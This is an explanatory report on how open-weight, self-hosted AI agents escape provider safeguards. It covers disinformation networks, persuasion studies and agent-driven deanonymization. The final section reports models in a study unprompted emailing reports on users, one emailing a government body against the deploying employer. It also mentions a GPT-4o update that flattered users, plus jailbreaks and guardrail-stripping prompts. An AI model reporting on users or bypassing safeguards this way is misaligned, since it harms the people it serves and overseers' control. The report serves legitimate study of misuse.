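# Safeguards against misuse of open-source AI agent tools that no provider controls

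## What does a provider control, and what is lost without one?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop. The model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. People use agents to write programs, sort mail, search the web and operate computers. The strongest models mostly run on the servers of the companies that built them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and customers reach them through accounts. A company that runs a model for customers in this way is a *provider*. Every request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can check who the customer is, block the request, look for abuse across many requests, close the account or take the model offline. Providers rely heavily on these powers, called *provider controls*, to limit misuse.

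An agent can run without a provider. Some developers publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, and free, open-source software can turn such a model into an agent. A person who runs both on hardware they own or rent has a *self-hosted* agent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, lists several ordinary reasons to want one: sensitive data can stay on the premises, the model works without an internet connection, researchers can study its insides, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt it. The same set-up also suits someone who wants to fill a forum with fake commenters or break into a water utility, because no provider can refuse them. Whether anything else can do the provider's job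 depends on what that job includes and where in the agent each part of it is done.

### The layers of an agent

The model is the bottom layer, a large file of numbers that takes in text (often images too) and puts out text. On its own it cannot open a web page or delete a file. A *serving program* loads the file into memory and answers requests for output; Ollama, a free program for running models on personal computers, is a common choice. The *agent framework* sits above that. It runs the loop, stores the agent's memory and connects the model to *tools*, which are any functions that the software can run for the model, from a web search to a command on the user's computer.

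One well-known open framework is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that users typically talk to through a chat app. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), it was released in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in late January 2026 after a trademark dispute. Within weeks it gathered over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of developers' interest. The paper divides the system into seven components, including one that links the agent to messaging services such as Telegram and Slack, one that holds its memory, and one that runs commands on the user's machine. The model is also a component, and a user can replace Claude or GPT with a model on their own disk without changing the code that runs the agent.

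Users extend OpenClaw with *skills*. *VeriGrey* (2026) describes a skill as a script together with a plain-language document on how to use it. The agent picks a skill by its description and then runs the script. Anyone can upload a skill to ClawHub, the companion marketplace, which had more than 40,000 entries by April 2026 according to *ASTELD* (2026). The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and add more skills on its own. An agent's abilities therefore come from many people, and the company that trained the model may know nothing about most of those abilities.

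A model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, but it never runs the tool itself. The program that called the model has to do that. Ollama's *Tool calling* gives an example in which a user asks for (11434 + 12341) × 412 and the program offers the model one tool for addition and one for multiplication. The model requests the addition, and the program works out 23,775 and returns it. The model then requests the multiplication, and the program returns 9,795,300. The loop ends when the model makes no more requests. Spring's *ChatModel Tool Calling* documents a programming toolkit that works the same way, in which the call to the model returns its tool requests unexecuted and the caller has to run them.

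### One request by two routes

Suppose a user whose copy of OpenClaw uses a provider's model asks in a chat app for the weather in New York and London. OpenClaw checks that it accepts messages from the sender, then builds a prompt from the question, its standing instructions, its skills and the earlier conversation. It sends the prompt over the internet to the provider, with a key that identifies the user's account. The provider's systems check the account and its limits, and filters examine the text. The model then outputs two tool requests, one for each city. These go back to the user's machine, where OpenClaw looks up the weather and sends the results to the provider, because the model needs them to write the answer.

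By this point the provider has handled the conversation twice. It did not run the look-up, and it cannot directly see what else happens on the user's computer. But an agent can do little useful work unless the results of its actions return to the model, and the provider can inspect whatever returns. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the automated checks on the company's most capable generally available models cover files, memory, search results and material from connected services as well as the user's latest message.

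With a self-hosted model, the order of steps, the framework and the weather skill stay the same, but the prompt goes only to an address on the user's own machine, where the serving program passes it to the model. IBM's *Tool Calling with Ollama* presents this as an advantage because the user needs no account and sends no data to outside servers. That is true only of the model, since the chat service still carries the question and the answer, and the weather service still receives two look-ups. No model provider sees any of it, however. OpenClaw's *Local models* warns that local models lack the safety filters of hosted ones and advises users to keep the agent's permissions suited to the task. That advice protects an honest user from an agent misled by a malicious message, but it cannot stop a user who means harm.

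### The controls, one by one

A provider has seven main controls: identity checks, refusal training, filters on input and output, monitoring, rate limits, bans, and withdrawal of a model. Some depend much more than others on the provider's servers.

Identity checks are the newest control and still patchy, and many customers probably never face one. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a physical government-issued photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, and asks organisations for their registration details, but only for "a few use cases". Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to prove a business's or a person's identity before using certain products or models, and one individual can verify only one account or organisation. That limit makes a later ban somewhat more effective, because the person cannot simply verify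 again under a new account.

Before release, developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with malware or fraud, and to tell these apart from legitimate questions on the same subjects. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) treats this refusal training as one layer among several. It is the only one of the seven that is stored in the model's weights.

Filters are separate systems that examine what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic calls its filters classifiers, and on the Fable models they run on every request. When one flags a request in the company's apps, a less capable model may answer instead. On the programming interface, the request stops unless the customer has configured a substitute. According to the 2025 account, a classifier can also have a milder effect, triggering extra instructions to the model mid-conversation when it detects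 a probable attempt to produce spam or malware.

These filters also block legitimate work, much of it done by security professionals. Anthropic's description of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. The group just below the prohibited one includes penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Testers do the same things as attackers and differ from them in who they are and what the owner has agreed to. Anthropic expects to block this work until it has better ways to restrict it to people it knows to be trustworthy. It also deliberately sets the filter to catch some harmless requests as a safety margin. A company can correct such a choice later. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, staff retrained the biology filter after launch to block many fewer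 benign requests, and users didn't have to install anything.

A provider can monitor activity across requests and over time, which helps it detect misuse that looks innocent one message at a time, such as an influence operation that posts ten thousand unremarkable political comments from coordinated accounts. Anthropic's 2025 overview describes a method that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of account-level misuse. Anthropic's investigators compare their findings with outside data and publish reports on the worst cases. Much public knowledge of how people misuse AI comes from such reports. Without a provider, there is nobody to stop the misuse or write it up, so a shortage of documented cases with self-hosted agents is weak evidence that few exist.

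Rate limits cap how much a customer can request in a given time. They can hinder misuse that needs volume, such as spam, but do little to prevent a single dangerous answer.

A provider can ban customers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. In the same period, banned users lodged 398,000 appeals and the company overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every nine or ten appeals. The total shows that the company uses bans on a very large scale, but it doesn't measure the number of criminals, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions, and one person can open many accounts. The appeals figures suggest that the company also makes a fair number of mistakes.

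As a last resort, a provider can withdraw a model it hosts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. After an update of GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face when the paper appeared. OpenAI cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. Anthropic's redeployment of Fable 5 to users worldwide also shows that a company can take a hosted model out of service and return it with changes.

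A provider's safeguards can fail. Users find *jailbreaks*, unusual prompts that get past the safeguards, often enough that Anthropic tracks them through a public reporting programme and has drafted a scale of their severity. Tse and colleagues add that some providers let customers train hosted models further, which can override a model's safety training even though the provider keeps the weights. They also say that providers have a limited view of how customers finally use the output. Self-hosting therefore means losing safeguards that are imperfect but that the provider can repair.

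### Three arrangements

Whether these controls apply depends on where the model comes from, not on whether the agent framework is open. OpenClaw is free software that anyone can change, but when it calls Claude or GPT, the provider can still filter its requests and close the account it uses.

Discussions of "local" and "cloud" AI tend to skip an arrangement between using a provider's own model and fully self-hosting one. Because the weights of an open-weight model are public, companies other than its developer can run it and sell access. For example, one configuration in OpenClaw's documentation has the framework use an account key to call Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on Ollama's cloud servers. The hosting company can close the user's account and inspect traffic, but it did not build the model and its rules may be quite different from the developer's.

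| Control | Open framework calling a provider's own model | Open framework calling an open-weight model on a third party's servers | Fully self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Yes, where the provider requires them | Yes, where the host requires them | None |
| Refusal training | Yes, and the user cannot reach the weights | Yes, if the host serves the model unaltered | Comes with the weights, but the user can undo it |
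| Input and output filters | Yes | Only if the host adds them | Only if the user installs them, and the user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | Yes | Possible for the host, impossible for the model's developer | None |
| Rate limits | Yes | Yes, if the host sets them | Only the limits of the hardware |
| Bans | Yes | The host can close the account, but the user can go to another host or download the model | None |
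| Withdrawal of the model | Yes, for all users | The host can drop the model, but copies elsewhere remain | None; existing copies keep working |

The right-hand column follows from how the controls work. Casper and colleagues say it is worth publishing filters along with an open-weight model, but that a user who has the model can trivially disable them. Tse and colleagues find that an earlier risk framework, written mainly with hosted models in mind, relies on the developer controlling the interface between user and model. All of its main tools for medium-risk models (knowing the customer, restricting inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs) assume this control. After publication, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, and further training can undo it, with an amount of effort that depends on the model's design. A company also cannot close a model once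 it has been opened, though it can open a closed one at any time.

The middle column is less certain because so much of it depends on the host's policy. A third-party host can do nearly everything a provider can, but whether it chooses to depends on commercial and legal considerations. Users who find one host too strict can also look for another with looser rules.

A person can also combine local and hosted models. OpenClaw's *Ollama* offers local models, hosted models or both together, and the framework can also keep a local model in reserve and switch to it when a provider returns an error. A provider may therefore see one step of an agent's work but not the next, even though the agent keeps the same memory and skills. If the provider bans someone's account, that person loses the provider's model but keeps the rest of the agent.

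Hardware and model quality still keep many people from running agents without a provider. OpenClaw's smallest managed set-up needs only 8 GiB of memory, which an ordinary laptop can supply, but the maintainers warn that a model which loads and answers a short question may still fail at a full agent task. Tse and colleagues judge that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from frontier models comes mostly from well-resourced groups. More importantly, though, they add that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

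### What a scan of exposed servers found

Nobody has counted self-hosted agents, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The closest thing to a count is *Silent Brothers*, a study of Ollama servers exposed to the internet. It was done by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Some owners change this setting, deliberately or carelessly, and then anyone who finds the server's address can use the model.

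The researchers scanned for 293 days, mostly in 2025, and found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most were transient, and 36% appeared only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the 7.23 million observations. About 5,000 hosts in this core combined high capability with an average uptime of 87%.

Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which shows that their models could drive an agent but not that the owners have connected anything to them. In Ollama's design, the model only requests a tool, and the calling program supplies and runs it. SentinelLABS therefore goes further than the evidence when it reads the figure as a sign that nearly half the servers can execute code and reach other systems.

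At least 201 hosts, or roughly one in 900, had standard prompts that tell the model to drop its guardrails. This is a lower bound because the researchers could read only the prompts that servers disclosed. A model already retrained to stop refusing would not need such a prompt. But having one does not prove a crime, since some owners may just dislike refusals.

The servers are in homes as well as data centres, and the estimated share in each depends on how hosts are classified. When hosts are sorted by network type, fixed-line telecom companies, which include household internet providers, account for 56%. When the same data are grouped into broader tiers, the largest cloud companies account for 32% and telecom and residential networks for another 32%. Between 16% and 19% of hosts could not be classified, depending on the scheme. The split matters because a cloud company can disable a machine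 it rents out, but nobody has a comparable way to disable a computer in someone's home.

Totals from other scans vary widely. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an earlier snapshot, has 10,600 high-confidence hosts. The blogger insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found over 25,000 in April 2026 with a query that had returned 1,139 the previous September, and attributed part of the rise to better indexing. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* has the highest figure in its title. The 175,108 figure is a cumulative count over 293 days, so it will exceed a snapshot and is not the number of servers open on any one day.

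More important, the scan found exposed servers but did not record what anyone did with the models. Most of these owners may be hobbyists or firms with a careless configuration. Outsiders do exploit such servers. For example, The Hacker News reports an investigation by the firm Pillar Security into a criminal service that searched for open model servers, tested them and resold access at a discount, while the owners paid for the electricity. The scan also misses servers that run other software and those of careful operators who want to hide, since they have every reason to keep the default setting, which leaves their machines private.

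Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, at 26% of hosts, and smaller sizes were nearly as common. Most models were also heavily compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. Judging by its name, gpt-oss-120b is about ten times as large. The scan is therefore a better guide to what thousands of people already run at home than to what a well-funded group could run in private.

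### Scattered responsibility, concentrated dependence

SentinelLABS uses the term "governance inversion" for a situation in which responsibility for how models are used is spread across many people whom regulators can barely identify, while those people depend on a few laboratories that cannot see what their models do after release. With hosted AI, the company that makes the model usually also answers for its operation. The servers SentinelLABS studied belong to thousands of unconnected people, and no company controls how they configure them. Yet the models on those servers come from very few sources. Meta's Llama ranked first, Alibaba's Qwen2 second and Google's Gemma2 third, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days of activity. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts.

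The ranking will soon be out of date, and it covers only Ollama users who left their servers open to the internet, who may not be representative of other operators. There will probably always be many more operators than developers, though, because training a capable model costs far more than copying one. A developer's decision about what to publish affects every operator, but its influence over any particular copy drops sharply on the day of release. The developer therefore has to do most of its work against misuse before then. The rest falls to those who still have some power over the operator: the company that rents out the server, the marketplace that distributes the skill, the court, or the owner of the system that the agent tries to enter.

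## Have disinformation campaigns moved to models they run themselves?

Some campaigns have. One Russian propaganda network has very probably moved from OpenAI's models to models on its own servers, and a network of fake accounts in the United States switched from OpenAI to an open-weight model with few restrictions. Other campaigns still use ChatGPT, and OpenAI still bans them. How much the move matters depends on what limited these campaigns before, and a shortage of text was probably not the main limit.

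### CopyCop

*Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the security company Recorded Future, is an early account of the Russian network known as CopyCop or Storm-1516. In the spring of 2024 the network had twelve websites that posed as American, British and French news outlets and had published over 19,000 articles. Most were real articles from outlets such as Fox News and Al Jazeera that a large language model (LLM), the kind behind ChatGPT, had translated or rewritten with a political slant. More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to the model, which asked for a conservative line against President Macron's policies. From leftovers like these, Recorded Future judged that the network very likely used OpenAI's models. By June Recorded Future (2024) had found 120 more sites, with over 1,000 invented journalists.

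According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by September 2025 the network had very likely switched to self-hosted models to write its articles. It had also set up about 300 sites that year, some in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

The evidence centres on John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely operates the sites, though he has denied that they belong to a Russian influence operation. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased, mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama (one altered so that it rarely refuses requests) and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to train on. Footage from a French television interview with him showed a script that calls Ollama, a program for running models locally. A domain linked to him had a login page for software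 typically used with self-hosted models. The Washington Post and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for his servers.

The claim that the network hosts its own models is well supported, but the evidence for which models it uses is much thinner. One article from February 2025 included generated text that gave the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2023. Recorded Future looked for uncensored Llama models with a similar cutoff and named the two most popular, one from the Dolphin series and one called Lexi, both altered versions of Llama 3 8B. These names are an educated guess, because Recorded Future itself gives Llama's cutoff as March 2023, models often output the wrong cutoff, and the analysis switches between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

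Self-hosting clearly protects the network from bans, but bans may not have been the reason for the switch. Dougan's public complaint was about bias, and with his own copy of a model he could at least try to train it toward the opposite bias.

The effect on cost is uncertain. A model with 8 billion parameters runs on a good home computer, and the network no longer pays a provider for each article. But somebody still has to buy and maintain the servers, which a military intelligence agency reportedly did for this network. Quality probably fell. Altering a model to stop refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and some of the 2025 articles contain stray text from failed attempts to get output in the format the operators wanted. Recorded Future sees this as a real constraint on the network. The altered model does not explain all the sloppiness, however, because the operators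 also left instructions in their articles when they used OpenAI's models.

Recorded Future describes CopyCop's methods as "broadly unchanged". The network still invents news outlets, makes deepfakes, stages interviews with supposed whistleblowers and relies on friendly influencers to spread the results. These methods seem to matter far more to its reach than the model does. In 2024 the articles that drew attention were the small share written by people. One of them claimed that President Zelensky had bought a former residence of King Charles, and a single social media post about it got over 250,000 views in a day. Of 35 new American-themed sites in 2025, only six had carried the network's own fabrications or received any mention on social media. The other 29 recycled the news. The generated articles mostly serve to make a site look like a working newspaper when a planted story appears on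 it.

That approach does get stories seen. Recorded Future says they routinely reach levels three and four of the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation's material travels, and have reached level five before. The scale doesn't measure whether people believe the material. The network was still active in November 2026, when YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) described fabricated claims about three candidates in the US midterms.

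### Other campaigns, including those that stayed

In the American case, Linvill and Warren's *Digital Yard Signs* (2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that posed as conservative voters and replied to other people's posts. In May 2024, one account said it was a language model trained by OpenAI. From June, posts began to include the name Dolphin, a model series that Recorded Future later linked to CopyCop. Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) describes the change as a switch to a model with fewer content restrictions. The posts don't show what machine the model ran on, so the operators may have rented access from a host with loose rules.

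The network's output rose sharply in mid-June, about when the model changed, but also just before the Biden–Trump debate, so the new model may have had little to do with the increase. The network made over 130,000 posts and received 5,584 likes and reposts, or roughly one for every 23 posts. A typical post got a few dozen views. Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year.

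Other operations have stayed with hosted models. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign that both used ChatGPT. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians set up a fake research centre for Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, produced much of the centre's published research.

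Olejnik (2025) argues in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that covert operators cannot safely depend on a provider that may expose them or cut them off. The argument is sensible, but some operators evidently still use hosted models. These models are usually better, and a banned account may be easy to replace.

This evidence does not give a usable estimate of how many campaigns have moved. OpenAI can detect only campaigns that use its models. For the two campaigns that moved, researchers identified the models largely because traces of them appeared in published text. A careful operator running its own model would leave no such traces and no activity for OpenAI to detect.

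### What an agent would add

CopyCop's early sites each uploaded an article about once an hour, which any scheduled program can do. An agent could also use its memory to play the same person for months, with a stable biography and opinions. It can read a discussion, answer a comment, and then answer the reply. It can compare how two versions of a message perform and drop the weaker one. One operator could also direct many such accounts at once, so that they support each other without repeating each other's words.

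*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls a group of agents like this a malicious AI swarm. Under the paper's definition, the agents have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

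In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run fake accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think human labour made such work too expensive and too slow to improve by trial and error, and that agents remove both limits. A swarm of agents could then plant the same view in many communities at once. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so they would be responding to a majority that does not exist. Crowds also lose their usual advantage in judgement when the opinions in them are not independent.

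The weak point is distribution, because if most of the 2016 material reached a small group of users, a larger supply of cheaper material may only reach the same group more often. Schroeder and colleagues answer that agents could map social networks and enter new communities with tailored appeals. That may well happen, and they say the harms depend on how platforms reward coordinated posting. But neither campaign that changed models comes close to their definition. The accounts on X tailored their replies to the posts they answered, but they worked only on X and never responded when anyone replied. CopyCop works across platforms, but people do the important parts.

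Two of the harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe do not depend on persuading anyone. A swarm could bury a journalist or politician in abuse that looks spontaneous until the target withdraws from public life. It could also fill the web with fabrications that end up in the training data of later AI models. They point to the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, whose hundreds of clumsy sites have few human visitors and appear to be written for the programs that collect training data. According to Recorded Future, Dougan has talked about the same aim. CopyCop's sites might serve that aim even though they go unread, and a self-hosted model that writes around the clock is well suited to it.

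Experiments show that models running on ordinary hardware can write political replies in assigned personas. Olejnik gave four small, locally run models eight political personas ranging from far left to far right. Each model replied in each persona to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum, once to the original post and once to the comment that had best answered it, producing 11,520 replies. Another locally run model scored how well the replies kept to their personas. The persona description affected the results more than the choice of model did. Replies to counter-arguments kept more closely to the assigned ideology and were more extreme.

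This was a limited simulation. The models posted nothing, no human scored the replies, and the model that scored them was a version of one of the four being tested. Olejnik's conclusion that fully automated production is within reach is fair for the writing itself, but the experiment did not test keeping hundreds of accounts active on a platform that tries to remove them, or getting real people to pay attention.

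### Persuasion and exposure

A campaign's effect on opinion depends on how persuasive each contact is and how many people it reaches. Two studies from 2026 reached very different conclusions.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a control conversation, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised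 money for that charity for years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did, which is a concern if the operator doesn't care about accuracy. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

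These experiments tested only hosted models from leading companies, but there is other evidence that open-weight models can persuade too. Olejnik cites earlier work by Hackenburg and others in which a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the size CopyCop is thought to use, matched or beat GPT-4o in several settings after special training.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the political views of people who had not agreed to a debate. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks as they would any other. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups kept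 an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a simple vote for or against a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects come to about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the group never saw the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics. But those who did see it moved only about 0.07 standard deviations, so passing remarks were much less persuasive than a conversation. People also rated the covert chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

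In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues compared two models in single open conversations. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 5 moved it by 0.82. So an operator who gives up hosted models keeps most of their persuasive power, provided they can run a model far larger than an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Neither study tested fake accounts on social media. The chatbot study concerns a company that manipulates its own users, who had come for help with other things. A fake account can go straight to a political argument, but the people there tend to have firm views already and can scroll past. The conversations in the first study lasted a median of 14 minutes, with paid participants. A reply that a few dozen people glance at is much closer to the passing remark. The accounts that Linvill and Warren found never reached a second message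 in a conversation, which is where a good conversational agent would start to matter.

A campaign can therefore have an excellent model and little influence. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to influence. X announced in September 2026 that it had found a China-linked bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, but only 200 of them were posting about the American policy debate over data centres. X gave no figures for reach, according to The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. Small effects can still matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. Agents that hold long conversations with people who want to talk would be more serious than anything the known self-hosted campaigns have done.

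### Why labels and watermarks fail

One popular safeguard is to make AI text recognisable. A model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the program serving the model picks one. A watermark biases those picks in a secret pattern that readers don't notice but a detector with the key can find. A provider runs the serving program, so it can watermark everything its customers generate. People who host a model themselves control that program and can leave out the watermark, as well as any metadata that records where a file came from. A visible label depends even more on the good will of the person posting.

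Developers can also try to build the mark into the model's weights, but Tse and colleagues point out that a user can remove it by changing the model. They expect the lack of reliable marks to make generated text harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise, and harder to trace after an incident. A labelling rule could also backfire slightly, because if only honest users label their text, readers may come to trust whatever has no label.

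Labels might not have done much against persuasion anyway, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that telling people a message is AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Investigators lose more, because a dependable mark would help them connect accounts that otherwise look unrelated. So far they have had to rely on operators' mistakes, such as stray instructions or posts signed with the model's name. Olejnik suggests looking instead for personas that are too consistent, since real people rarely keep so closely to one tone and ideology across subjects. Platforms could do this whichever model wrote the text, though an operator who knows about the method can presumably ask the model for a less consistent persona.

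## What can open-source agents add to surveillance?

An agent that can follow an online discussion well enough to join in can also keep files on the participants. Surveillance takes four steps: collecting data, linking it to a person, interpreting it, and reporting the result to someone who can act on it. Agents greatly reduce the work of linking and interpreting, but help less with collecting, which depends mostly on access to the data. In experiments, some open-weight models do this work about as well as hosted ones, but there is very little public evidence of anyone using a self-hosted agent for it.

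### Where the savings are

Suppose a police force wants to know who plans to attend a banned demonstration. Ordinary software can already collect public posts that mention the place and date. An agent can also follow leads from one page to the next, but it cannot see private messages or phone records unless somebody gives it access. Finding the person behind a pseudonymous account can take an investigator hours. Language models are fairly good at separating real plans to attend from jokes, news and tourists' questions, which keyword searches do badly. Reporting the findings always took little work, but an agent can send a report as soon as it finds something.

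Automating the interpretation of video can save police a lot of work. Olcott (2026), in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, a Financial Times article, describes cameras and software from the Chinese company Hikvision that let police find footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat". The previous system could retrieve footage automatically only if the police had a matching image. Hikvision's system is a commercial product rather than an open-source agent, but it saves the same kind of work, because officers no longer have to watch the recordings from cameras that were already there.

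The savings also depend on who the target is. Watching the public involves so many people that feasibility depends on the cost per person, and even a low error rate produces many false suspicions. An employer watches far fewer people and usually owns their computers, so collecting data is nearly free. When the target is one person, a security service gains little from an agent because it can already afford an investigator, while a stalker with no training gains much more.

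### Putting a name to an account

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts and remove names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent then searched the web for each person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. It cost $1 to $4 per profile. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, so the agent mainly makes identifying people cheaper.

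One in ten of the names was wrong, which is a serious problem if a police force acts on them. The researchers acknowledge that the test was easier than real life, because people who post their LinkedIn profile are not trying to hide. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, the agent found 25% to 52% of them.

A harder test used a fixed sequence of model calls instead of an agent. The researchers tried to match people's comments in a large Reddit film forum to their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. When the system was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This method is therefore a much greater risk to people who post often than to those who post rarely, who are still fairly safe from it.

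Lermen and colleagues did not publish their agent, and their other tests relied on hosted models. The evidence on open-weight models comes from *AgentDoxx*, for which Wen and Li (2026) produced 822 fictional interviews about using AI at work. Each interview drew on web pages about a real person who had introduced themselves on Reddit, but left out names and other direct identifiers. The agents could make up to ten web searches per interview, and the researchers hid any results that came from the Reddit forum where the person had appeared.

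The five best of fifteen configurations identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of those five used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. An operator with a strong enough open-weight model can therefore avoid a provider without giving up accuracy. On a sample of easier interviews, Kimi K3 identified 97% of the people, while Llama-4 Maverick, an older open-weight model, identified 43%. Without web search, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of all 822 people from what they had learned in training.

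Some models' confidence ratings also indicated which of their guesses were likely to be correct. When Wen and Li kept only the guesses marked as highly confident, the share that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% in the six strongest configurations. This is useful for searching thousands of accounts and following up only the likely matches.

These people had public careers and had advertised them, so the figures are not an estimate for the general population. The interviews also contained details from the pages the agents were looking for. On average, a configuration confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's employer, subject and publications are easy to find and point to one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

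Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Replacing revealing details with false ones lowered average accuracy from 75% to 34% but made the interviews partly untrue. Telling the model to protect privacy worked best, lowering average accuracy to 22% and Kimi K3's from 97% to 7%. However, someone who runs their own agent can leave that instruction out. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, add that safeguards against linking can make an agent worse at legitimate tasks.

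A provider might not be much better at preventing this misuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking it because it consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless. A provider could still notice one customer running these tasks on thousands of profiles, and self-hosting removes that chance. That loss matters much less when a stalker has only one victim.

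### An office assistant that informs on its user

Employees may hand over the data themselves. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (June 2026), Jeong, Pham and colleagues studied what happens when an organisation gives people an AI assistant and sets it to report on them. The researchers built the assistant with smolagents, an open-source agent framework, and tested it with ten models, three of them open-weight.

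The test had 330 fictional scenarios set in companies, education and police forces. In each, the user asked the agent to summarise a folder of ten documents and a contact list. The agent also had a tool for sending email. In 303 scenarios, half of the documents contained traces of something reportable, from a cover-up of battery fires to an employee's job search, politics or religion. The other 27 contained nothing reportable.

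At first the agent's instructions told it to act according to its values and didn't mention reporting. Six of the ten models sent reports anyway. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did so in a small share of scenarios, the open-weight GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3 and two GPT models sent none. Dangers to the public prompted the most reports, and reporting those is closer to whistleblowing than to spying, but GLM 5.1 and the Gemini models also reported personal matters. In over a third of its runs on personal matters, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead emailed a government body to complain about the employer's surveillance of staff.

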